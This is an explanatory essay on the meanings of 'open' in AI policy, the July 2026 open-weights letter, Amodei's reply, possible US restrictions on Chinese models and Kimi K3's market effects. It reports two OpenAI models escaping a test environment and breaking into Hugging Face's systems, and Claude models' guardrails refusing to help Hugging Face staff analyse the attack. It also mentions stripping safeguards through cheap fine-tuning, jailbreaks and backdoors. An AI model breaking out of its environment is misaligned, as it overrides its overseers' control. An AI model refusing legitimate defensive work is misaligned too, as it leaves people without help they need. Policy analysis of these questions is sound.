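# Open markets and open models in AI safety arguments

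## Four things that "open" can mean in AI policy

Openness in AI policy concerns who, besides the company that built an AI system, may obtain it, study it, build on it or compete with it. The term comes from software, where anyone may read, change and share the source code of an open-source program. An AI system has more parts than a program, and different companies control them, so "open" has come to describe largely unrelated conditions. In arguments about AI safety, it can mean at least four things: new firms can enter the market, anyone can download the model, outsiders can obtain data, or outsiders can test the model.

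The sentence "open AI is safer because it prevents concentration" can mean four things, depending on what is open. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Microsoft and Meta, makes a similar argument when it warns that reliance on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". If the market is open, the sentence means that many firms sell AI and none of them controls it alone. If models are open to download, it means that no company can ration or switch off a model once thousands of people have copies. If data is open, it can mean that large firms lose an advantage their rivals could not buy. If models are open to auditors, it can mean that the developer is no longer the only one who knows about a model's faults. All four claims could be true, but they rest on different facts, and evidence for one often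 doesn't support the others.

### Weights, hosted models and structured access

A developer trains a model by running training code over a very large body of data on specialised chips. This produces a set of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that weights set how the model prioritises different parts of its input, and so define its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights, the code that runs them and enough computing power can use the model without the training data.

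Many developers keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model. Customers of such a hosted model send requests through a chat window or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). A server belonging to the developer or a cloud company computes the reply, and the weights never leave the server. Customers can sometimes alter a hosted model. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which let customers fine-tune ChatGPT (train it further on their own examples), but only on OpenAI's servers and under its rules about what material they could use.

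Structured access means that the provider decides who may do what with a model and can withdraw permission. It can be as broad as a paid chat service or as narrow as special permissions for one laboratory. The provider's control can get in the way of legitimate work. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but those models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work.

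Publishing a model's weights permanently ends structured access to it, whereas a developer can open a closed model at any time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer gate access, monitor use or roll back the release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, so this list does not come from opponents of open weights. The host of a closed model can also fix a fault for every user at once, while a developer that has published weights can only offer a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

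Outsiders can also remove a published model's safeguards by further training. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the cost at under $200. That figure does not apply directly to the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that these take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so for now the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

### The four meanings

Competitive entry is a new firm's ability to start selling in a market, whether it trains models, hosts them or builds products on them. A start-up that trains its own coding model, keeps the weights secret and takes customers from an established seller has fully entered the market. A market's openness also depends on how easily customers can switch supplier, and the obstacles may have little to do with the model itself. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), give the example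 of CUDA, the programming interface for Nvidia's chips. Developers who have built their systems around it find it hard to move to another maker's hardware. Customers also stay for other reasons, and according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), many still pay several times the price of an open model for a closed one.

Weight release means publishing a model's weights for download. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did this with its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence that permits commercial use, modification and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Meta has also published the weights of its Llama models, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence, and a use policy prohibits certain applications. R1 and Llama are both open-weight models because anyone can download their weights. "Open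 source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition is influential, reserves it for systems that people may use, study, modify and share for any purpose (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). The definition requires detailed information about the training data but doesn't require developers to release the data itself.

Data access is permission to obtain data used to build or improve a system. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, gives everyone this access. Its effects depend heavily on who receives the data. A rival wants data to build a competing product, and gains at the holder's expense. A researcher may want the same data to look for faults. For example, investigators found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset. Public access serves both purposes, but it can also let anyone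 copy private health records or copyrighted work. If an authority made a company share data with its competitors under a duty of confidence, researchers and the public would learn nothing from it.

Evaluation access is permission and the technical means for outsiders to test a model. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before OpenAI deployed it in December 2024. Such access is neither a market condition nor a release, because it doesn't change the number of sellers or give the public copies of the model. The depth of testing varies widely, from sending the model questions to inspecting its weights.

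Participants in the debate easily overlook this last kind of openness, in which a developer lets a government laboratory or a hired auditor look inside a model but publishes nothing. Brookings, for example, contrasts open-weight models with closed ones, whose inner workings are examined "only by the people within the companies that developed them". That may describe common practice, but keeping a model closed doesn't require it.

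### How each can change without the others

Closed models can exist in a competitive market. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for many of the same customers with models whose weights they withhold. Nobel and colleagues accept that closed models may support meaningful competition if the interfaces and plug-in systems around them are open, because outside firms can then build products on several models and customers can switch between them. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to data and tools that Anthropic published and OpenAI and Google adopted, helps make this possible, but only as long as the dominant firms keep following it.

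The reverse case is a monopolist that publishes weights. Suppose one company owned nearly all the servers able to run a large model and put its best model up for download. Everyone could have the file, but almost everyone would have to rent the company's machines to use it. No company is in quite that position, but companies have opened their technology for similar commercial reasons. Google released its Android phone system openly and, according to Nobel and colleagues, gained customers and a firmer hold on them without gaining competitors in operating systems. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls the practice of opening valuable components where this suits a firm's own goals "strategic market openness". Its examples include Google, whose open releases brought customers to its AI servers.

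Releasing weights can still affect competition by helping entrants. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the shares of open and closed models shift with their relative price and capability, as one would expect if the two competed. How much a release helps entrants is an empirical question that can't be answered just by noting that the weights were published.

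A developer can also release a model's weights without its training data. In their 2024 essay, Nobel and colleagues argue that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. Training loses information as it compresses the data into weights, so nobody can recover the data from them, just as nobody can work out a cake's exact ingredients and method from the finished cake. An outsider can fine-tune the weights, but cannot retrain the model from scratch or move it to a different architecture without Meta's unreleased data. The argument is sound for successors to Llama, but would go too far as a claim about market entry in general, because a firm can also enter by hosting Llama, selling a product that runs on it, or training its own model on other data.

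The one real overlap is that releasing a model's weights also provides much of the access needed to evaluate it, since anyone who can download the model can test it without permission. Outside researchers can study its internal workings and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. However, they test only the model itself, and don't see the filters a company places around its hosted version or the records of how real users fared with it.

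### Five questions to ask of a claim

Smith and colleagues observe that debates over openness increasingly turn on which elements developers disclose, to whom and under what conditions. An argument about safety has to answer two further questions, which concern reversal and harm:

1. What does the proposal open: a market, weights, data or testing?
2. To whom: everyone, rival firms, paying customers, approved researchers, a government body?
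3. On what terms?
4. Can anyone withdraw the access later?
5. Which harm is it supposed to reduce?

Terms of use matter only as far as someone can enforce them. The provider of a hosted model can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but a developer that has published weights has little more than the text of its licence to rely on. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

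Some of these four kinds of openness are easier to reverse than others. Nobody can recall weights or a dataset once others have copied them. A developer can end a tester's permission at any time, though the tester keeps what they learned. An open market can also close, for instance when a large firm buys its challengers or restricts an interface that other businesses depend on.

Safety arguments usually concern one of four kinds of harm. Misuse is deliberate harm by a user. Accidents and misaligned behaviour are damage that no user intended, including damage from a system that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Concentrated power is control of the technology by a few companies or governments. Undetected faults are defects that stay hidden because nobody with a reason to look for them has been able to examine the system.

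A measure can reduce one of these and increase another. Tse and colleagues list outside scrutiny and "market deconcentration" as separate benefits of open weights, and misuse and accidents as separate risks. Under accidents, they note that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. They leave out loss of human control because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse than selling the same model in closed form, and they say they will add it if the evidence changes. The risk of misuse should also be compared with that of a closed model, since, as Smith and colleagues note, widely available proprietary models also enable misuse at scale.

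These questions make the sentence about concentration easier to judge. If "open" means weight release, the proposal is to reduce concentrated power by permanently releasing the weights to anyone with suitable hardware, under a licence that is hard to enforce. A supporter can hold that the gain is worth a greater risk of misuse, but has to argue for that trade-off rather than hide it by just calling the proposal "safer".

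"Open" can also mean that new competitors can enter the market. The dispute is then about how competition affects companies' conduct. Critics of concentration, whose case Nobel and colleagues report, say that dominant firms face too little competitive pressure to invest in safety. Defenders of concentration reply that regulators can monitor a few firms more easily than many. Neither argument depends on whether anyone publishes model weights.

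### Openness component by component

The fullest attempt to break the word "open" into parts is *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Parth Nobel, an engineer, and the legal scholars Alan Rozenshtein and Chinmayi Sharma. They replace the division of AI systems into open and closed with "differential openness", in which each of a system's eight components has its own scale from closed to open. Irene Solaiman had already described a gradient of release methods in a 2023 paper, which they cite. They extend the idea well beyond the model, from the electricity supply to the people who do the work.

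| Component | What it covers | Example towards the open end | Example towards the closed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, data centres, electricity | Chip capacity for rent from competing cloud firms | Proprietary chip designs, private power deals |
| Data | Material for training, fine-tuning and testing | Common Crawl | Private medical or company records |
| Source code | Code that trains the model and code that runs it | Code under a permissive licence | Code for Claude and Gemini |
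| Model weights | The numbers that result from training | DeepSeek R1 | Claude and Gemini |
| System prompts | Standing instructions that accompany each user's request | Claude and Grok, whose developers publish them | Gemini |
| Operational controls and records | Filters, documentation, logs | Public documentation of a model | Logs of real use |
| Application layer | Chat interfaces, plug-ins, connected tools | Chat software that users can host themselves | A provider's own app as the only way in |
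| Human layer | Researchers, engineers, people who rate outputs | Staff who may freely change employer | Staff under non-compete agreements |

The scales are useful when something goes wrong. The article gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would need the training data to learn whether it included enough night scenes and enough people like the victim, the weights to study how the system reached decisions, and the logs to find out whether it detected the woman. Publishing only the weights would help with just the second of these inquiries.

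In practice, developers open very few components. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten leading models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Six had public weights, two of those under restrictive licences. Only Nvidia had opened even part of its training data, for its Nemotron 4 model. The researchers found no public audit logs or continuing performance figures for any of the ten.

The article's most important claim is that one closed layer limits what openness in other layers can achieve. An open-weight model that can run only on a handful of proprietary chip clusters is still controlled by whoever owns those clusters. An open-source application built on a hosted model inherits that model's limits on transparency and user control. Conversely, open weights are more useful when cloud services work easily with one another. Some effects are hard to foresee. When Apple adapted its devices to run Stable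 Diffusion, an open image generator, it promoted both an open model and its own closed hardware.

A closed layer limits a model's openness without cancelling it, to a degree that depends on the model. Chips severely limit the use of the largest open-weight models, but only mildly limit the use of those small enough to run on a local machine. The authors count running models locally among the benefits of released weights.

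The taxonomy leaves out market structure, although the article around it discusses market power and competition law at some length. The eight scales grade components, whereas market structure is a relation between firms. If a newcomer with a small market share and the market leader publish equally good weights under the same licence, they receive the same grade on the weights scale. But the newcomer's release may weaken the leader's hold on customers, while the leader's may wipe out the income of smaller firms that depend on selling access to their models. According to Nobel and colleagues, Meta aims for something close to this with its free Llama models, which put rivals that charge for access at a disadvantage. Closed models raise the same difficulty, because a model with five close substitutes and a model with none can have identical grades on every scale. To tell whether a release reduces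 concentration, one has to know who else sells a comparable model, what a newcomer would have to buy from the firm it hopes to challenge, and what it would cost a customer to switch.

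## The July 2026 letter for open weights and the proposed ban on Chinese models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models. Four days later Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), reported signs that the US government might ban such models. In 2025 officials had considered four ways to restrict them. They could put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. They could also issue a security advisory, write rules to protect domestic supply chains, or let American companies host Chinese models only if the hosts guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would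 stifle innovation blocked all four plans, but some of them had since left.

The same week, senior officials defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's hosted models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for Chinese firms that did this covertly and on an industrial scale, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

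Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared on 24 July. More companies signed over the following days, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July. The letter does not mention China. Its signatories defend open weights in general, whereas officials had been discussing Chinese models, so someone could accept most of the letter and still favour the ban.

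### What the letter's claims depend on

The signatories argue that open weights make access cheaper, increase competition, give customers more control, help defenders, allow more people to test the models and leave fewer single points of failure.

Releasing weights makes access cheaper, because a startup or university that downloads a model avoids the cost of training one and doesn't pay frontier prices for routine tasks. The signatories present this as an economic benefit. It would be a safety benefit only if the people who gained access did more to prevent harm than to cause it, and lower prices don't favor people who prevent harm, since a fraudster saves as much per task as a hospital does.

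The signatories expect competition among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, which they say will keep the gains of AI out of a few hands. This would make AI safer only if open weights help newcomers compete and competition reduces harm. Competition plausibly reduces concentrated power, but people inside the signatory companies disagree about its other effects. On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Willison, intense competitive pressure was one of their main worries, and the letter's 1,324 signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. OpenAI had signed the letter for open weights. Supporting both letters requires believing that open weights spread power without adding much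 to the pressure on leading companies to rush.

Customer control comes from both the market and the weights. A business with its own copy of a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and move to another host. It can also keep running the model if the provider has to withdraw it, as Anthropic had to with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that they stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

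Customers who gain control also take on work that a provider would otherwise do. Microsoft offers Chinese open-weight models on its cloud, but according to company documentation quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly and leaves customers to assess the risks. Customer control therefore improves safety only if customers have the skill and motive to test the models they run.

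The signatories argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability. Their best evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face. When closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, the company used open models on its own machines, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A refusal can clearly delay defenders in an emergency. But attackers can download the same open models, so the argument also depends on defenders gaining more from them than attackers do.

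That probably varies by field. A software company can often patch a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Open models may also be too weak for defence. British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, so a defender relying on it would not have had the comparable model that the signatories call for. A provider could instead give security teams a hosted model with fewer restrictions, if it vetted them before an emergency.

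The claim about testers concerns evaluation access, which open weights provide as a by-product. The signatories compare open models with open-source software, where many readers find and repair faults. The comparison is weakest on repair, because a programmer who finds a bug in source code can usually see and correct the faulty line, whereas weights contain no readable lines. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator who wants wider restrictions on Chinese models, warns that auditing gives only limited assurance that an open model has no backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input).

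Outside testers do evaluate closed models, though the signatories write as if they didn't. Just Security reports that until 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's published evaluations covered only American systems, including closed ones such as OpenAI's o1. Releasing a model's weights lets anyone test it, but doesn't ensure that the best-equipped testers will.

The warning about single points of failure is correct about interruptions. If a provider goes offline or a government orders it to cut customers off, companies with their own copies of the model can keep using it. The warning is much less convincing about defects. If a thousand companies run Kimi K3, an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. Even if the true figure is far lower, open weights could concentrate risk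 in a few widely copied models. The signatories' argument depends on several independently trained models being in wide use, which publishing one model's weights doesn't guarantee.

The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Waiting for evidence can be reasonable with a hosted model, because the provider can change or withdraw it once harm appears. With published weights, the evidence comes too late to do much about that model. The signatories concede that the developer no longer controls the weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting their developers from requirements to reduce risk.

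### Amodei's reply

In his reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei accepts most of the market claims. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories were more cautious than this suggests, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. His objection still matters, because their argument about defence fails if broad access helps attackers more.

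Amodei opposes a ban because he thinks it would address neither of his two main fears. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government builds models more powerful than America's and uses them for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and he suggests that the most dangerous model might go only to China's army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights can add to this danger because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce it, since the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

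That is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't cover alignment problems, which can cause harm without any bad actor. A law-abiding company could give a misaligned model control of important systems and suffer or cause damage. A ban might reduce that danger if the company switched to a better-aligned model.

Amodei proposes three measures instead, and each acts on a different kind of access:

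- **Chips.** He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. This restricts an input that developers need. It depends on his premise that China can't make enough chips of its own to train models more powerful than America's.
- **Distillation.** He wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. This limits how rivals may use hosted models, and works only if providers can tell a rival's requests from a customer's. Anthropic has since said that new safeguards cut the reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90 to 99%, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. The company acknowledged costs, including lost revenue and possible disruption for legitimate users.
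- **Testing.** He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This concerns evaluation access, and leaves it to the tests to show whether open models are riskier.

Testing protects people only if a bad result changes what the developer does. An American regulator could require an American company to act on a bad result, but has little power over a Chinese developer that publishes weights from China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that, if there is no global testing, the United States could make access to its market depend on passing safety tests, whatever a model's country of origin. That would give foreign developers a commercial reason to take part, but it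 would not stop anyone from downloading a model that had failed.

### What each side stands to gain

The signatories and Anthropic both have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and demand for them grows as people run more models. According to Zhou, Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models that was among the first signatories. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open alternatives threatened its prices just as it was preparing to go public.

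Anthropic opposes the ban, but its motives are still open to question because the chip controls and action against distillation that Amodei prefers would also slow some of its cheapest competitors. One anonymous source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source named no company in the published account, and Amodei insists that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban.

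These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, especially the convenient ones, but they don't refute them. They also make some claims more credible, because those claims go against the interests of the side making them. Companies that profit from open weights have reason to play down the fact that release is irreversible, yet the signatories concede it. Anthropic would gain by denying that open weights strengthen competition, yet Amodei largely accepts that they do. The facts both sides accept are probably sound. They disagree mainly about whether wider access helps defenders or attackers more.

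### Why nobody can recall published weights

A published model is a set of files. People who have downloaded it can copy, share, alter and run it without contacting the developer. Their copies still work if the developer deletes the original, tightens the licence or goes out of business. Users can strip out safeguards by further training and, as Özcan and colleagues point out, can also get round them by jailbreaking the model (wording requests so that it ignores its rules). A later ban can only threaten people with penalties, so it mainly affects those who obey the law or have something to lose.

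No ban could remove Kimi K3 from the world, but restricting its use could still affect crime. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even at one byte per parameter, the files would fill 2.8 terabytes, and running the model at a useful speed takes a cluster of expensive chips. Few criminals own one. Many would use a copy hosted by a company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. If American hosts had to drop the model, some attackers would find it harder to use. Others would turn to hosts abroad, which might monitor them less, or rent general-purpose machines and run it themselves. The Decoder concludes that an American ban would do little to curb the cybersecurity risk and would protect the market position of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

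The case for a ban is stronger if the worry is about lawful use. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws when users prompted it on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security reports this finding and adds that code written for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. Cotton describes a more direct route, in which large defence contractors write software with tools from the coding company Cursor, which based its coding agent on a Kimi model. A ban could reduce these risks because the businesses creating them would obey it.

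A ban on all commercial use would still be a blunt way to do this, because much of the risk lies in particular uses, such as writing software for the armed forces. The government could restrict those uses without stopping a shop from using the same model to sort customer emails. A general ban would also deprive American companies of a cheap supplier and reduce competition for the closed laboratories. Just Security, which favours targeted restrictions, argues that a ban without published test results would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

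### What each legal tool can reach

The proposed "ban" could take several legal forms, which would affect different people. An Entity List designation restricts what American companies may send to the listed organisation. A company that downloads public weights from Moonshot exports nothing, so Axios's description of a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence seems too strong for weights that are already public. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) is already on the list, yet Just Security notes that the major coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models. A listing would make it harder for Moonshot to obtain American chips and might deter cautious customers.

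Sanctions could do more, because they can forbid payments and contracts. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. If sanctions prohibited such agreements, large American cloud companies could not lawfully offer Kimi K3 under that licence. Sanctions would not affect private copies held by hobbyists or criminals.

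Transaction rules come closest to the ban that officials reportedly discussed. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department could use its information and communications technology programme to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. In June 2024 the department used the programme to prohibit the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. It could prohibit Moonshot's products in the same way. In January 2025 the department prohibited a category of technology for internet-connected vehicles from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, and it could likewise prohibit a category of AI models.

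The Kaspersky ban is a weaker precedent for model weights. Antivirus programs need constant updates from their maker, so a rule that cuts off the updates soon makes installed copies useless, but weights need nothing more from Moonshot once they are downloaded. A transaction rule could therefore remove Kimi K3 from the catalogues of large American hosts, which are few and easy to inspect, but it would be hard to enforce against a company quietly running its own copy.

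Purchasing bans apply only to those seeking government money, but they can reach further into the supply chain. An agency can refuse to buy Chinese models, products built on them, or anything from a contractor that uses them. Cotton asked the Commerce Department on 29 July to extend existing bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. Violations are hard to detect because an agency that asks which model a product runs on may have to take the vendor's word for it.

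### What the government has done since

The White House did not use its main AI policy to ban Chinese models. Its framework, completed around the start of August, invites companies to submit closed models for voluntary review before release. It expressly excludes open models once they have been released, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials were still negotiating separate restrictions on Chinese models.

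The Entity List has remained a threat. In June, before the dispute over Kimi K3, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Zhou found in mid-October that the government had not listed Chinese open-weight developers over distillation or broadly banned their models from the commercial market.

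On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the letter. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, though agencies can ask for exceptions, as Bot Mutiny reported in *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It doesn't stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

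The order treats a hosted service and a set of weights alike, although most of the department's reasons concern the service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence services wide access to private companies' infrastructure, so officials' prompts could reach the Chinese state. An agency that ran the published weights on its own isolated machines would send no prompts to DeepSeek. The department also warns that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and this concern applies to local copies.

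Congress has considered going further. Zhou describes a House bill from 1 October that would bar federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to ten named companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and to "derivative models" whose weights or training outputs come substantially from theirs. The aim is to stop vendors from renaming or lightly altering a restricted model. Neither proposal was law in mid-October. Zhou expects that such measures could still lead companies that sell to the government to avoid Chinese models altogether, since that may be simpler than keeping two versions of a product.

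In November, new rules from the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to the advanced American chips and servers they use to train their models, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese firms that could not import the chips had been using them in overseas data centres. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited this loophole for years. Moonshot expects to go 12 months or more between major releases, instead of the usual six, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, the rules would delay future models, whether open or closed, but everyone who already has Kimi K3 would keep it.

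### What a developer can do before release

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so they have to limit misuse beforehand. They can test the model and withhold the weights if the results are bad. They can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities, which should last longer than training it to refuse. Refusal training leaves the abilities in the weights, and a little further training can bring them back. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it.

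One way to leave an ability out of a model is to filter the material that teaches it from the training data. This probably has only a limited effect on hacking, because a model that understands how software works, and can find and repair faults in it, already knows much of what an attacker needs. Filtering may work better for more specialised dangerous knowledge, as in parts of biology, though an attacker with the right documents could still supply some of it. Amodei also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. Such methods generally aim to confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can leave out of the published version.

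Filtering also conflicts with one of the letter's main arguments, that defenders should have open models that can simulate attacks. A developer that removes attack skills from the public weights removes them for defenders too. It could host an unfiltered version for security teams it has vetted, but those teams would again depend on its permission.

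## Kimi K3 and whether released weights open the market

The signatories of the July letter expect open weights to increase competition. Kimi K3 offers a way to check this, because Moonshot began selling access to the model on 16 July 2026 and didn't release the weights until 27 July. Between those dates K3 was a hosted model like its American rivals, except that Moonshot had promised to release it. The share prices of several rivals fell sharply during that period. Customers signed up for Moonshot's own service so fast that the company ran short of computing power and suspended new subscriptions, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

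K3 therefore added a competitor before its weights were public, and would have done so even if it had stayed closed. Releasing the weights could add more competitors. How much the weights help a newcomer depends on what the newcomer wants to sell.

### Training models, hosting them and building on them

A company can train models, host models that others have trained, or build products on them. The table gives invented first-year costs, in millions of dollars, for a start-up entering each of these markets. The first number in each cell is the cost if no good open model exists, and the second is the cost if the start-up can download one like K3. Without an open model, the host would have to train its own, assuming no closed developer will license it one.

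| Cost (illustrative) | Training a model | Hosting a model | Building a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 500 → 100 | 500 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Data | 60 → 40 | 60 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Staff | 120 → 90 | 135 → 15 | 8 → 8 |
| Servers for customers, or fees to a host | 60 → 60 | 60 → 60 | 6 → 3 |
| Distribution (sales, marketing, support) | 50 → 50 | 10 → 10 | 10 → 10 |
| Total | 790 → 340 | 765 → 85 | 26 → 23 |

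The release cuts the host's costs by 89%, the trainer's by 57% and the product company's by 12%.

The trainer saves this much only by building on K3 instead of starting from nothing. A model can improve considerably without a new base. *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI's model card attributes all of its gains to post-training, the later stages of training that sharpen a general model's skills. Z.AI owned that base, but a company that downloads K3 could attempt similar work on it. The company would still need $340 million in this example, and it would depend on others to publish better base models. If no one did, it would need the full $790 million to get one.

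DeepSeek R1 also helped would-be trainers through its reported training costs. DeepSeek reported that training the base model had cost $5.6 million, and a later account put the main stage that turned it into R1 at about $294,000. Estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's figures left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts doubted them. If the figures were roughly right, start-ups learned that training a strong model was cheaper than they had thought, which was useful even to those that never downloaded R1.

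Releasing weights matters most for hosting, because nobody can host a model without a copy of it. Moonshot lowered hosts' costs further by publishing some of the software it uses to run K3 efficiently, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes. The release brought in new sellers immediately, but it did little to lower the price on the first day. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Most charged exactly what Moonshot did, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

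Moonshot also requires hosts to sign a separate agreement once their group's annual revenue passes $20 million. The host in the example spends $85 million a year, so it must pass that threshold to break even. Any host of that size will have to negotiate with a competitor. The licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, exempts purely internal use and use through Moonshot's "certified inference partners".

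This arrangement suits a developer that is short of servers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that American chip controls make releasing weights more attractive, since a model can then spread on other companies' machines. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* adds that Moonshot can make deals with those companies for a share of the revenue.

Product companies save the least, because they never had to train a model. They gain mostly from cheaper access and more bargaining power. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), businesses are moving routine coding, summarising and customer service to cheaper models and keeping expensive ones for hard problems. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less.

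K3 cost less to run than some closed models but more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its standard set of tests on K3, 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than on Claude Fable 5. But the same tests cost $640 on Grok 4.5, a closed model that scored slightly lower. K3's price per token was moderate, but it used about twice as many tokens as the median model, and it was the slowest of the six models compared. A product company trying to keep costs down might well have chosen Grok 4.5. K3's licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

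### How investors reacted to R1 and K3

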